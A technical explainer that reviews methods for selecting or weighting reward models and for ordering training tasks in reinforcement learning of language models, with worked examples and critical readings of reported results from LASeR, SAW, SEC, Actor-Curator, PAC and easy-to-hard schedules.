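The simplest way to combine reward models is to average their scores. This uses all the available information, but every reward model has to score every answer, and the scores may be on different scales. Suppose one reward model gives two answers −50 and −54, and another gives them −220 and −200. The averages are −135 and −127, so the second answer wins because the second reward model's scores are further apart. That wider gap doesn't make the second reward model more reliable.

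Developers can instead pick one reward model at a time, which avoids the problem of scale and saves computation but ignores the others. Or they can keep every reward in the sum and change the weights during training.

### How LASeR picks a reward model

Nguyen and colleagues presented LASeR, their system for picking one reward model at a time, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. For each batch of 16 prompts, it goes through five steps:

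1. The language model converts each prompt into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the system averages these lists into a single context, c.
2. The LinUCB algorithm gives each reward model k a score and picks the one with the highest.
3. The language model writes 30 answers to each prompt. The chosen reward model scores them, and the system draws ten pairs per prompt, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred.
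4. The language model trains on these pairs.
5. The system converts the training loss into a payoff and updates its record for the chosen reward model.

The score in step 2 is

c·θ_k + α√(cᵀA_k⁻¹c)

The first term is the predicted payoff of reward model k on prompts like these. The second is an uncertainty bonus, as in UCB1, which is large when the selector hasn't tried this reward model on similar prompts. The constant α scales the bonus. After each batch, the selector adds ccᵀ to the matrix A_k and payoff × c to the vector b_k, then recalculates θ_k = A_k⁻¹b_k.

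For example, suppose the context is (1, 0) for mathematics and (0, 1) for stories. Let α be 1, and let A_k start as the identity matrix and b_k as zero. A reward model used on three mathematics batches, with a payoff of 0.8 each, has θ = (0.6, 0). On the next mathematics batch it scores 0.6 + √(1/4) = 1.1, while an untried reward model scores 0 + 1 = 1. On a batch of stories, both score 1, because the mathematics batches gave no information about stories.

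Step 4 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of answers without turning the scores into a separate reward signal. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(β × (r_preferred − r_rejected))

Here r is how much the log-probability of an answer has risen since the previous round of training, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Before any training, both values of r are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31 if r is 10 higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one.

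The payoff is 1 if this loss is among the lowest fifth of losses so far, 0 if it is among the highest fifth, and scaled proportionally in between.

### What LASeR gained

Nguyen and colleagues trained the language model Llama-3-8B on common-sense questions, school mathematics and exam questions from many subjects. The table gives the average accuracy over the three types of question.

| How the reward models were used | Average accuracy (%) |
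|---|---|
| LASeR | 76.32 |
| All four, training on the pairs they agree about most | 75.41 |
| Qwen only | 75.13 |
| One at a time, in a fixed order | 74.95 |
| Zephyr only (highest on the leaderboard) | 74.87 |
| One at a time, at random | 74.74 |
| All four, averaged with weights that adapt during training | 74.05 |
| All four, with scores averaged | 73.65 |

LASeR scores 1.45 points higher than Zephyr, the single reward model ranked highest on the leaderboard. Qwen was the best single model on these tasks, and LASeR's lead over it is 1.2 points. LASeR's lead over the fixed order is 1.4 points, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't search for a better order. They trained each method until it stopped improving, which took 25 rounds for random choice and the fixed order but only 10 for the others, including LASeR.

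The scores in the table come from single runs. Nguyen and colleagues also ran three of the methods with five random seeds, and the averages were 76.4 for LASeR, 75.3 for the agreement method and 74.8 for Zephyr. The standard deviations on individual tasks were below half a point, so most of the gain is probably real. On the exam questions, though, LASeR led the agreement method by only 0.25 points, less than either method's standard deviation.

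Part of the improvement comes from using more than one reward model. Training on a single reward model gave 73.6% on average across the four, and switching among them at random raised this to 74.7%. Choosing among them well, instead of at random, added another 1.6 points.

Random switching did much worse on ordinary user requests. Nguyen and colleagues trained on prompts for creative writing, analysis, coding, factual questions and mathematics, and had GPT-4o compare the resulting models' answers, with a correction for length. LASeR won 56% of comparisons against Zephyr alone, 59% against Eurus, 63% against Qwen and 67% against OLMo. It won 71% against the fixed order, 73% against averaged scores and 78% against random choice. This suggests that random switching was worse here than using any one of the four alone. Selection was also easier than it might be in practice, because each batch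 contained only one kind of prompt. LASeR used Qwen for about half of the mathematics prompts and favoured OLMo and Eurus for creative writing.

LASeR was also the fastest method in a comparison on school mathematics. Averaging the reward models' scores took about twice as long, because all four models had to score every answer. Using the models in a fixed order took three times as long as LASeR, mostly because it needed more rounds.

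Two further results suggest that little of the gain on reasoning came from following the learner's progress. Nguyen and colleagues trained a selector on the user requests, froze it, and then used it to train a new copy of Llama-3-8B on the reasoning tasks. The average was 76.24%, practically the same as with a selector that kept learning. When they replaced LinUCB with Exp3, which ignores the prompts, the average was 76.39%. The main benefit seems to have come from identifying the good reward models, which a selector could do once without continuing to learn.

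*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) also uses a bandit to choose reward models, and calls LASeR the only earlier system to do so. The paper argues that existing methods start with no knowledge of the reward models and explore too little. Its system first estimates how reliable each reward model is from existing preference data. It then updates these estimates during training with Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible value for each option and picks the option with the highest value.

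### Low training loss as a selection criterion

Low loss only shows that a reward model's rankings are easy to learn, so a reward model with simple preferences could meet LASeR's criterion more easily than one with correct preferences.

Consider a hypothetical case in which one reward model always prefers the longer answer and another usually prefers the correct one. A language model can easily learn to favour longer answers, so after one training step the preferred answers might have gained 10 more in log-probability than the rejected ones. Correctness depends on the details of each calculation, so the gap for the second reward model might be only 2. With β = 0.1, the losses are 0.31 and 0.60. The selector would then choose the first reward model more often, and the language model would write longer and longer answers while the falling loss made training appear successful.

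In LASeR, the bias might instead favour short answers, because each reward is the log-probability that the reward model assigns to the whole answer, and every additional word lowers it.

On reasoning tasks, the loss includes a second term, which is lower when the language model already assigns high probability to the preferred answers. The selector therefore has some tendency to favour reward models that give high scores to answers the language model was already likely to write. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the selector may also favour, without good reason, a reward model built from the same base model as the language model, because language models tend to score their own writing higher than other writing.

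LASeR's robustness tests address only part of this concern. Adding a medium level of random noise to the reward models' scores lowered its accuracy on school mathematics by 0.55 points, compared with 1.6 points for the fixed order. This criterion can detect random noise because inconsistent rankings are hard to learn and keep the loss high, but it would miss a consistent preference for long answers, which would keep the loss low.

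In a second test, closer to the problem, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the reward models with automatic measures of reasoning quality and added some that agree poorly with human judgments. LASeR lost 0.13 points, while the fixed order lost 2.15. At least one of the measures, perplexity, gives nearly the same score to most answers, so it offers no easy pattern to learn. None of the tests deliberately included a scorer with a simple, consistent bias.

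Some evidence also supports the criterion. On school mathematics, Zephyr and Qwen were the two best reward models to train on alone, and they also received the highest payoffs. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a criterion based on the correct answers, which gave credit when the preferred answer was right and the rejected one wrong. Average accuracy fell to 73.87%, below random choice. They don't explain why, but one possible reason is that this criterion gives no credit for pairs in which both answers are right, although the model may still learn from them.

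So with four reward models that had all done well on a leaderboard, low loss was a useful guide to quality. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs at least one of the reward models to agree with human judgment on each prompt. Even when one does, low loss doesn't guarantee that the selector will choose it.

### Changing the weights of several goals

Reward models are alternative estimates of the same quantity, so a selector can safely drop a bad one. Criteria like accuracy and brevity, however, are separate goals, and developers usually want to keep all of them. They typically add up the rewards for these criteria using fixed weights.

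Fixed weights can rule out some good compromises. Suppose three possible policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on accuracy and brevity. The third is a reasonable compromise, and neither of the others beats it on both goals. But for any weights that add up to 1, the third policy's weighted total is 0.45, while at least one of the others has a total of 0.5 or more. Training that maximises a fixed weighted sum would therefore never choose it.

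In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this argument to support changing the weights during training. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clear step-by-step reasoning. They report each run's Pareto front, the saved models that no other saved model beats on one goal without doing worse on another.

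Their hypervolume-guided method keeps the developers' weights. After each step, it measures how much the new model adds to the hypervolume, which is the volume of score combinations that the Pareto front equals or exceeds. It then multiplies the total reward in the next step by

0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(added hypervolume)

The factor is 0.5 if the model adds nothing and approaches 2 if it adds a lot.

With GRPO, this factor should have no effect. Doubling every reward in a group doubles both an answer's distance from the average and the standard deviation, so its advantage stays the same. The runs with and without the factor therefore differ only by chance, unless something else enters the reward, such as a penalty for diverging from a reference model. In Lu and colleagues' GRPO results, accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +1.8 points, and average answer length by between −82 and +81 tokens. These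 figures may therefore be a rough measure of how much two identical runs can differ.

Their gradient-based method does change the individual weights. For each goal i, it calculates a gradient ∇J_i, the direction in which the network's parameters should move to improve that goal. It then updates the weight:

w_i ← w_i × exp(ηI_i / μ), where I_i = ∇J_i · (sum of all the gradients)

Afterwards it rescales the weights to sum to 1. The constants η and μ control the size of the change. A goal gains weight if its own gradient is large or if improving it also helps the others.

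Suppose the gradients are (2, 1) for accuracy, (1, 1) for clarity and (−1, 1) for brevity. Their sum is (2, 3), so the values of I are 7, 5 and 1. With η/μ = 0.1, equal weights would become 0.42 for accuracy, 0.35 for clarity and 0.23 for brevity. Similarly, in the real run, the weight for brevity soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy, which was slower to learn.

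Lu and colleagues compared this method with three hand-picked sets of weights, which gave accuracy a weight of one half, one third or one quarter and divided the rest equally. They didn't search for better weights. For this comparison, they used a declining learning rate and effectively switched off clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy, because their derivation doesn't allow for it. The hypervolume experiments used the same fixed weights with clipping on and a constant learning rate. The table shows, for each algorithm, the set of fixed weights that gave the highest accuracy. Each cell gives accuracy, answer length in tokens and clarity.

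| Training algorithm | Fixed weights, changed settings | Gradient-based weights, changed settings | Fixed weights, ordinary settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6% / 831 / 0.95 | 83.6% / 650 / 0.98 | 83.7% / 650 / 0.97 |
| REINFORCE | 76.4% / 1,375 / 0.83 | 80.2% / 1,202 / 0.87 | 79.8% / 872 / 0.99 |
| RLOO | 83.0% / 824 / 0.94 | 82.0% / 701 / 0.98 | 83.0% / 565 / 0.97 |

Under the changed settings, the gradient-based method usually does better than fixed weights, especially in answer length. Under ordinary settings, fixed weights do as well as the gradient-based method when training with GRPO, and they produce much shorter answers with the other two algorithms. The method's gain over the best fixed weights is therefore doubtful, even without tuning those weights. Lu and colleagues ran REINFORCE with a constant learning rate three times and reported the run that improved fastest. They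 mention no repeated runs for the other experiments.

They also had limited success with two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, for which shorter answers always meant lower accuracy. No choice of weights can remove such a conflict. They do not prove that changing the weights leads to compromises that fixed weights miss. Their theorem shows only that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the updates shrink fast enough.

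### Giving more weight to rewards that vary

The gradient-based method also slows training, because each reward needs its own pass through the network. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *SAW* that each training step took 159 to 189% longer with two rewards. Lu and colleagues' method needed about 9% fewer steps than fixed weights, a reduction far too small to offset the longer steps.

SAW, released in June 2026, weights rewards using only the scores that training already produces. It calculates each reward's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, over all the answers in a batch. Each reward's weight is its coefficient divided by the sum of the coefficients for all the rewards. This adds less than 3% to the training time.

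A model learns some rewards sooner than others. Once it has nearly mastered one, the remaining differences in that score are mostly noise, but they can still outweigh differences in a reward that the model is only starting to earn. This example adapts one from He and colleagues and treats four answers as the whole batch.

| Answer | Nearly mastered reward | New reward | Sum with equal weights | GRPO advantage | Advantage with SAW |
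|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.00 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.63 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 | −0.82 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 | −0.82 | −0.58 |

Only answer 1 earns any of the new reward. With equal weights, answer 1's advantage is zero, and training reinforces answer 2 instead. SAW divides the first reward's standard deviation of 0.021 by its mean of 0.97, which gives 0.022. For the new reward, it divides 0.017 by 0.01 and gets 1.73. The new reward therefore receives 99% of the weight, and training reinforces answer 1.

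GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalizes each reward separately before adding them up, doesn't solve this problem. It stretches the small differences in the first reward to the same scale as those in the second, and answer 2 still comes out ahead.

SAW depends on the assumption that the variation in a nearly mastered reward is noise, but in the example, answer 2 might really be better than answer 1. The coefficient also rises when a reward's average is lower, not only when the reward varies more. If a reward is either 0 or 1 and the model earns 1 with probability p, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 when p is a half and about 10 when p is 1%. So a faulty judge that gave a point to one answer in a hundred at random would receive 91% of the weight when paired with a reward that the model earns half the time.

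The weights also depend on the choice of zero point. Adding 1 to every score for the new reward in the example wouldn't change the differences between the answers' scores, but it would cut that reward's weight from 99% to 44%. He and colleagues list this sensitivity among SAW's limitations.

SAW was tested on calling software tools, with rewards for correctness and format, and on summarizing Reddit posts, with rewards for quality and conciseness.

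| Task | Model size | Algorithm | Equal weights | Gradient-based weights | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling (% correct) | 1.5 billion | GRPO | 32.55 | 33.41 | 33.53 |
| Tool calling (% correct) | 1.5 billion | GDPO | 33.82 | 33.93 | 34.02 |
| Tool calling (% correct) | 3 billion | GRPO | 36.27 | 35.60 | 36.35 |
| Tool calling (% correct) | 3 billion | GDPO | 35.58 | 36.43 | 36.62 |
| Summaries (out of 20) | 1.5 billion | GRPO | 18.20 | 18.76 | 18.80 |
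| Summaries (out of 20) | 1.5 billion | GDPO | 18.80 | 18.94 | 19.07 |

SAW has the highest score in every row, but its lead over equal weights in tool calling ranges from 0.08 to 1.04 points. He and colleagues averaged four evaluations of each trained model and don't mention repeating the training, so some of these differences could be due to chance. They also didn't tune the equal weights. In tool calling with GRPO, the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so correctness has six times the range under equal weights. A larger fixed weight for format might have produced much of the same gain.

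Other methods use similar signals. *DVAO* (2026) bases the weights on the variance of the rewards and limits the size of the resulting advantages, while *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) reduces the influence of rewards that the model has already saturated. *What to Edit Next* (2026) trains a model to suggest follow-up edits to images, using five rewards, but changes only the weights for length and diversity during training. The other three weights stay fixed so that an unusual batch can't lower them.

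### Training on one group of criteria at a time

Developers can train on each goal in turn instead of changing the weights in a sum. Lan, Xiong and colleagues tried this in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (March 2026), using HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with criteria from experts. For a question about treating cardiac arrest, an answer earns 10 points for the correct depth of chest compressions and 9 for the standard dose of epinephrine. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, checks which criteria each answer meets. The criteria stay the same during training, while some other systems rewrite them.

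The usual reward is the share of available points earned. Lan and colleagues divided the criteria into five groups: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. In each pass through the training data, only one group counted towards the reward. They compared this with the usual reward over five random seeds, using the experts' points as fixed weights without tuning them.

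| Model | All criteria together | One group at a time, fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Training was also about twice as fast, because the judge had fewer criteria to read for each answer.

Lan and colleagues explain the gain by proving that a weighted average varies less than its parts, as long as the parts have equal variance and aren't perfectly correlated. They measured a variance of 0.10 for the combined reward and 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate groups. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a smaller spread doesn't by itself weaken the training signal. The gain may have more to do with training on each kind of criterion for a period without the others obscuring it.

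A person chose the order in advance, so these results support hand-planned schedules more than adaptive selection. Lan and colleagues then added a selector. Before each pass, it trains five copies of the model on part of the data, each with a different group of criteria. It evaluates the copies and runs the full pass with the group whose copy performed best.

With Qwen3-4B, five randomly chosen fixed orders averaged 0.712. The selector scored 0.718 when the trials used 10% of the data, 0.738 with 20%, and 0.746 with 30%, which is three points above the fixed order in the table. At 30%, the five trial runs together need 1.5 times as much computation as the main training, but running them in parallel adds only about 30% to the time.

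Part of this gain may come from the way Lan and colleagues measured it. They split the questions into 4,000 for training and 1,000 for evaluation and don't mention a third set for choosing among the copies. If the selector used the evaluation questions, it had 15 opportunities to pick whichever copy happened to do well on them. The judge that supplied the training reward also graded the final answers. In another experiment, they trained with a smaller judge, Qwen3-4B, which scored the resulting answers at 0.84, while Qwen3-32B scored them at 0.66. They didn't check Qwen3-32B's grades against a stronger judge.

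The selector could use some groups more than others, but at all three trial sizes it used each of the five exactly three times in 15 passes, so it changed only the order. Developers could copy that order into a fixed schedule and skip the trials, but Lan and colleagues don't report whether it works as well in a new training run.

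## Adaptive curricula compared with random and hand-designed task orders

Lan and colleagues' selector changed which criteria counted towards the reward. A curriculum selector keeps the reward the same and chooses the tasks, such as the mazes a robot practises in or the problems a language model tries to solve. The obvious alternative is uniform sampling, which gives every task the same chance in every batch. Uniform sampling needs no measurements and can't get stuck on a bad task, so a selector improves on it only if its good choices help more than its mistakes hurt.

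### Learning progress

An adaptive curriculum can favour the tasks on which the learner is currently improving. In 2017, Graves et al. and Matiisen et al. both proposed bandit algorithms that select tasks this way, with learning progress as the payoff. Scores stay flat on tasks the learner has mastered and on tasks far too hard for it, so neither kind gets much practice. Matiisen et al. also treated a falling score as a reason to practise a task, so that the learner would return to tasks it was forgetting.

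*Ladders of Thought* (2026) describes a recent version for language models. It groups reasoning problems by the number of steps in their solutions. A group's payoff is its current accuracy minus a moving average of its past accuracy, and the selector uses the payoff to update its estimate Q of the group's value:

new Q = α × payoff + (1 − α) × old Q

Suppose a group's accuracy has averaged 40% and is now 46%, which gives a payoff of 0.06. With α = 0.2, an old estimate of 0.01 becomes 0.02. Each update reduces the weight of old payoffs, so the estimate for a task that was useless early on can rise quickly once the task becomes useful. UCB1's estimates could not do this in the robot-hand example.

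### Estimated regret

Research on unsupervised environment design treats the curriculum as a game between a program that generates levels, such as maze layouts, and a learner that tries to solve them. In PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, the generator looks for levels with high regret. A level's regret is the gap between the best possible return on it and the learner's return. An impossible level has no regret, because even the best policy fails. If the game reaches an equilibrium, the learner's highest regret on any level is as low as any policy can achieve.

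Nobody knows the best possible return on most levels, so practical systems estimate it. PAIRED trains a second learner and compares the two learners' returns. Prioritized Level Replay, from 2021, generates random levels, scores them and replays the ones with high scores. One of its scores, MaxMC, is the highest return the learner has had on a level minus the return it now predicts. Another, positive value loss, is the average amount by which results exceed the learner's predictions, counting shortfalls as zero.

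In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested these scores, MaxMC and positive value loss, on 2,500 navigation levels for a simulated robot trained with Prioritized Level Replay. The levels were spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate and had no correlation with how much the robot's results varied between success and failure. Positive value loss was a little better, but it fluctuated so much that mastered levels often scored high. Both scores depend on the robot's predictions, which Rutherford and colleagues suspect were poor because the robot could sense only part of its surroundings.

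The problem was the estimates of regret, since regret itself worked well when the researchers could calculate it. To do so, they trained only on solvable levels and used the failure rate as the score. When training included impossible levels, the same score did badly because it gave those levels the highest priority.

### Success near one half

A simpler criterion is to practise tasks that the learner sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. Suppose the reward X is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the learner passes with probability p. The average of X is p. Because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the average of X² is also p. The variance is therefore

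average of X² − (average of X)² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of its success-or-failure outcome is p(1 − p). The slope of this variance is 1 − 2p, so it rises until p = 0.5, where it peaks at 0.25, and then falls. It is 0.09 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and zero at p = 0 or 1. The researchers who use this quantity call it learnability. It multiplies p, the chance of a success to learn from, by 1 − p, the room left for improvement.

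Rutherford and colleagues built a level selector based on learnability. By default, it tests the current policy on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability and draws half of each training batch from them. The other half is random, and the selector renews the list after 50 updates. In single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar average success rates, but this one did clearly better when each method was tested on its own worst levels. With four robots, the learnability selector beat all the other methods, while none of the regret-based methods beat uniformly random levels. The selector applies only to deterministic tasks with a pass-or-fail result. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since used the same score, and *DiscoGen* (2026) lists it with regret and positive value loss as a standard objective.

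*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to choose language-model training questions by p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on a question. It shows that, under some assumptions, the improvement from one small training step on a question is at most p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on the network. The result holds for several common algorithms, including PPO and RLOO. This bound implies that a question the model nearly always or nearly never solves can't help much, but it doesn't guarantee that a question with p = 0.5 will help.

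GRPO weakens the argument, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation. Foster and colleagues point out that this cancels the p(1 − p). What remains depends on how one measures the size of an update. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, use the average absolute advantage. A correct answer has an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and occurs with probability p. A wrong one has an advantage of −p/√(p(1 − p)) and occurs with probability 1 − p. Ignoring the signs, the average is

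2√(p(1 − p))

This also peaks at p = 0.5, with a value of 1, but it is still 0.6 at p = 0.1. The average squared advantage is 1 for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so by that measure GRPO gives equal weight to all difficulties in that range.

### Tasks that fool the criteria

If a faulty grader passes half of all answers at random, the pass rate p stays at 0.5 whatever the model learns, so the task keeps the maximum learnability score of 0.25. The average absolute advantage also stays near its maximum. A selector that uses either criterion will keep choosing the task even though the model learns nothing useful from it.

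The improvement measure in Actor-Curator can be wrong in the same way, because Gu and colleagues calculate it on the answers that the model has just trained on. Suppose the random grader passes two of four answers, giving them advantages of +0.5 and the other two −0.5. If training makes the passing answers 10% more likely and the failing ones 10% less likely, the measured improvement is (2 × 1.1 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.05, even though new answers would still pass half the time.

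Learning progress handles this case correctly in the long run, since a random grader produces no lasting trend. Its weakness is noise. Suppose the selector estimates progress by comparing the pass rates in two windows of 16 attempts each. At p = 0.5, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25/16 + 0.25/16) ≈ 0.18

A task on which the learner has stopped improving will therefore appear to gain 18 points or more about one time in six. With ten such tasks, the largest apparent gain will average about 27 points. A real gain of 5 points would be too small to detect. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would require 800 attempts per window.

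Counting falling scores as progress makes this worse, because noise then raises the payoff whether the score rises or falls. In the same example, the average payoff of a stagnant task would be about 0.14. This noise is also largest at p = 0.5, so a selector meant to follow progress may choose tasks of middling difficulty only because their scores fluctuate most.

### Three selectors for language models

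Self-Evolving Curriculum (SEC) divides the training problems into categories, usually by difficulty. It updates a value Q for each category with the formula above, using the average absolute advantage as the payoff, and is more likely to pick categories with higher Q. GRPO already calculates the advantages, so the selector adds almost no computation.

Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics and three kinds of puzzle. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In Zebra puzzles, it uses written clues to match people or houses to properties. In ARC-1D, it infers a rule from three examples. The models trained on three difficulty levels of each puzzle and then attempted a harder level.

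| Hardest test | 3B: random | 3B: easy to hard | 3B: SEC | 7B: random | 7B: easy to hard | 7B: SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 47.9% | 32.1% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 44.2% | 55.5% |
| Zebra | 28.5% | 32.9% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 31.1% | 35.5% |
| ARC-1D | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 43.6% | 42.8% | 41.8% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 7.5% | 5.4% | 10.0% | 13.8% | 15.0% | 17.5% |

The smaller model gained from SEC on all of these tests. With the larger model, random order was better on Countdown, ARC-1D and the easier mathematics test MATH500. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already learn from hard problems and needs less guidance. The AIME gains of 33% and 27% are relative, and each amounts to about one more solved problem because the test has only 30 problems.

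Actor-Curator's curator, a network with 0.6 billion parameters, picks each training batch from a random pool of problems, which don't have to be sorted into categories. Gu and colleagues prove that the curator's regret over T steps grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3) × V^(1/3), where V is the sum over all steps of the largest change in any problem's usefulness from one step to the next. If usefulness keeps changing at a steady rate, V and the bound both grow in proportion to T, so the bound doesn't guarantee that average regret per step shrinks.

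They tested it on Qwen2.5-3B against uniform sampling, SEC and PCL, which predicts each problem's success rate and prioritizes problems near 50%.

| Test | Uniform | SEC | PCL | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 44.7% | 58.9% | 57.2% | 62.1% |
| Zebra | 35.1% | 36.0% | 34.1% | 37.6% |
| ARC-1D | 26.7% | 27.9% | 26.4% | 36.4% |
| MATH500 | 83.0% | 81.0% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 30.0% |

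Actor-Curator scored highest on four of the five tests, and uniform sampling scored highest on MATH500. Actor-Curator's lead on AIME is two problems out of 30. PCL, which targets a success rate of one half, beat uniform sampling only on Countdown. Each figure is the highest score from evaluations run every 10 steps over the first 100 training steps. Taking the maximum favours methods whose scores fluctuate more. Training took about 9% longer with the curator.

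Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, argue that a large update isn't necessarily a useful one. Their August 2026 method starts from the average absolute advantage a of each task over a recent window. It then fits a straight line to the task's average reward in that window and takes the slope k as a measure of progress. The task's value is

a × (1 + k / sum of the absolute slopes of all tasks)

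Suppose a is 0.8 for logic puzzles, 0.6 for mathematics and 0.5 for code, and the slopes are 0, 0.06 and 0.02. The resulting values are 0.8, 1.05 and 0.63, so mathematics overtakes logic puzzles, where the rewards have stopped rising. Thompson sampling then picks the tasks.

The formula only partly corrects SEC. A randomly graded task has a slope near zero, so it keeps all of its high a, and another task can overtake it only by making enough progress. Because of the division, slopes of 0.0006 and 0.0002 would also give the same values as 0.06 and 0.02, so once every task has stalled, noise determines the adjustment.

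Yu and colleagues ran each method with three random seeds. In one setting, the model trained on all three kinds of puzzle at once, and in the other it trained on mathematics, code and logic puzzles. DUMP is another bandit selector based on the absolute advantage. The last column gives the average for models that each trained on a single task.

| Training tasks | Model | Uniform | SEC | DUMP | PAC | Separate models |
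|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three puzzles | 3B | 25.5% | 26.7% | 25.5% | 30.2% | 35.8% |
| Three puzzles | 7B | 33.1% | 34.0% | 33.3% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| Mathematics, code, logic | 7B | 43.5% | 47.2% | 48.7% | 51.7% | 56.5% |
| Mathematics, code, logic | 32B | 55.6% | 57.8% | 58.9% | 60.0% | 64.1% |

The standard deviations are about 1 point, so PAC's lead over uniform sampling is well outside the noise, but its lead over DUMP with the largest model is not. With the 7B model in the third row, PAC's gain came from logic, where it raised the score from 64.0% to 88.8%. Code was practically unchanged at 21.8%, and the mathematics average slipped from 45.0% to 44.6%. With the 32B model, much of the gain came from MATH500, where uniform sampling scored 64.8%. That baseline is suspiciously low, because the 7B model scored 72.7% with uniform sampling.

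Ablations in the third setting support the case for measuring progress. PAC scored 9.5% higher than a version that used only the advantage and 3.0% higher than one that used only progress.

### How SEC did in other groups' tests

Both later papers used SEC as a baseline, so we can check whether its original gains hold up. This table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on hard test puzzles, and each cell gives the score with uniform sampling, then with SEC.

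| Who ran the test | Training | Countdown | Zebra | ARC-1D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One kind of puzzle | 47.9 → 54.2 | 28.5 → 34.5 | 31.3 → 38.1 |
| Gu and colleagues | One kind of puzzle | 41.0 → 51.5 | 30.5 → 27.5 | 19.5 → 18.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | All three together | 41.8 → 42.8 | 25.4 → 31.2 | 25.1 → 32.7 |
| Yu and colleagues | All three together | 28.5 → 27.1 | 25.1 → 28.8 | 22.9 → 24.0 |

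SEC's advantage shrank or disappeared in most of the repeats. With all three puzzles together, the average gain was about 5 points in the original experiment and about 1 point in Yu and colleagues' version. The repeats weren't exact replications, because Gu and colleagues used a different training algorithm and the groups measured scores at different points in training. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's, and SEC's learning rate and temperature both need tuning. The same incentive could have inflated the original results, as well as those for Actor-Curator and PAC, which no other group's experiments here have tested.

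### Easy-to-hard schedules

A hand-planned schedule avoids the selector's measurement problems. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared several schedules with uniform sampling and with SEC. They divided each set of problems into four levels, from trivial to hard. A strict schedule trains on one level at a time, while their two gradual schedules mix the levels and change the proportions over time.

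The more successful of the two uses a bell curve that slides along the levels. At step t of T, the centre of the curve is at

x = 3 × (t/T)^β

and a level numbered 0 to 3 gets a share of the batch that falls with its distance from x. The constant β controls how soon the curve leaves the easy levels, and another constant, σ, controls its width. With β = σ = 0.5, a quarter of the way through training x is 1.5, so the easy and medium levels each get about 49% of the batch and the other two about 1% each. The second schedule follows a cosine curve and has no settings.

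The table gives accuracy on the hard level for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. Blocksworld is a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, and MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Schedule | Qwen: Blocksworld | Qwen: Countdown | Qwen: MATH | Llama: Blocksworld | Llama: Countdown | Llama: MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 21.1% | 18.1% | 46.3% | 38.9% | 47.9% | 22.0% |
| Strict easy to hard | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% | 0.0% | 11.2% | 28.0% |
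| Cosine | 0.0% | 15.8% | 47.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| Bell curve, best of three settings | 32.9% | 41.0% | 48.7% | 44.1% | 46.5% | 32.3% |
| SEC | 13.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% | 35.8% | 27.5% | 33.1% |

The bell curve beat SEC in five of the six columns and uniform sampling in five. SEC lost to uniform sampling in four. Parashar and colleagues think a success rate of one half is too low to move on, much as a student needs a firm grasp of school mathematics before starting calculus.

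The comparison favours the bell curve, though, because each of its scores comes from the best of three settings. For Qwen on Blocksworld, the three settings scored 32.9%, 10.5% and 2.0%, and the last two were worse than uniform sampling. The best setting for Blocksworld scored only 18.9% on Countdown, where another reached 41.0%. A developer picking one setting in advance could easily have done worse than with no curriculum. Finding the right setting takes several training runs, which an adaptive selector is supposed to make unnecessary.

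Some of the baselines are also unreliable. Llama scored 22.0% on MATH after training with uniform sampling, down from 24.1% before any training, so part of every method's lead in that column comes from a baseline run that made the model worse. For Qwen on Blocksworld, Parashar and colleagues report 21.1% for uniform sampling in one comparison and 26.3% in another.

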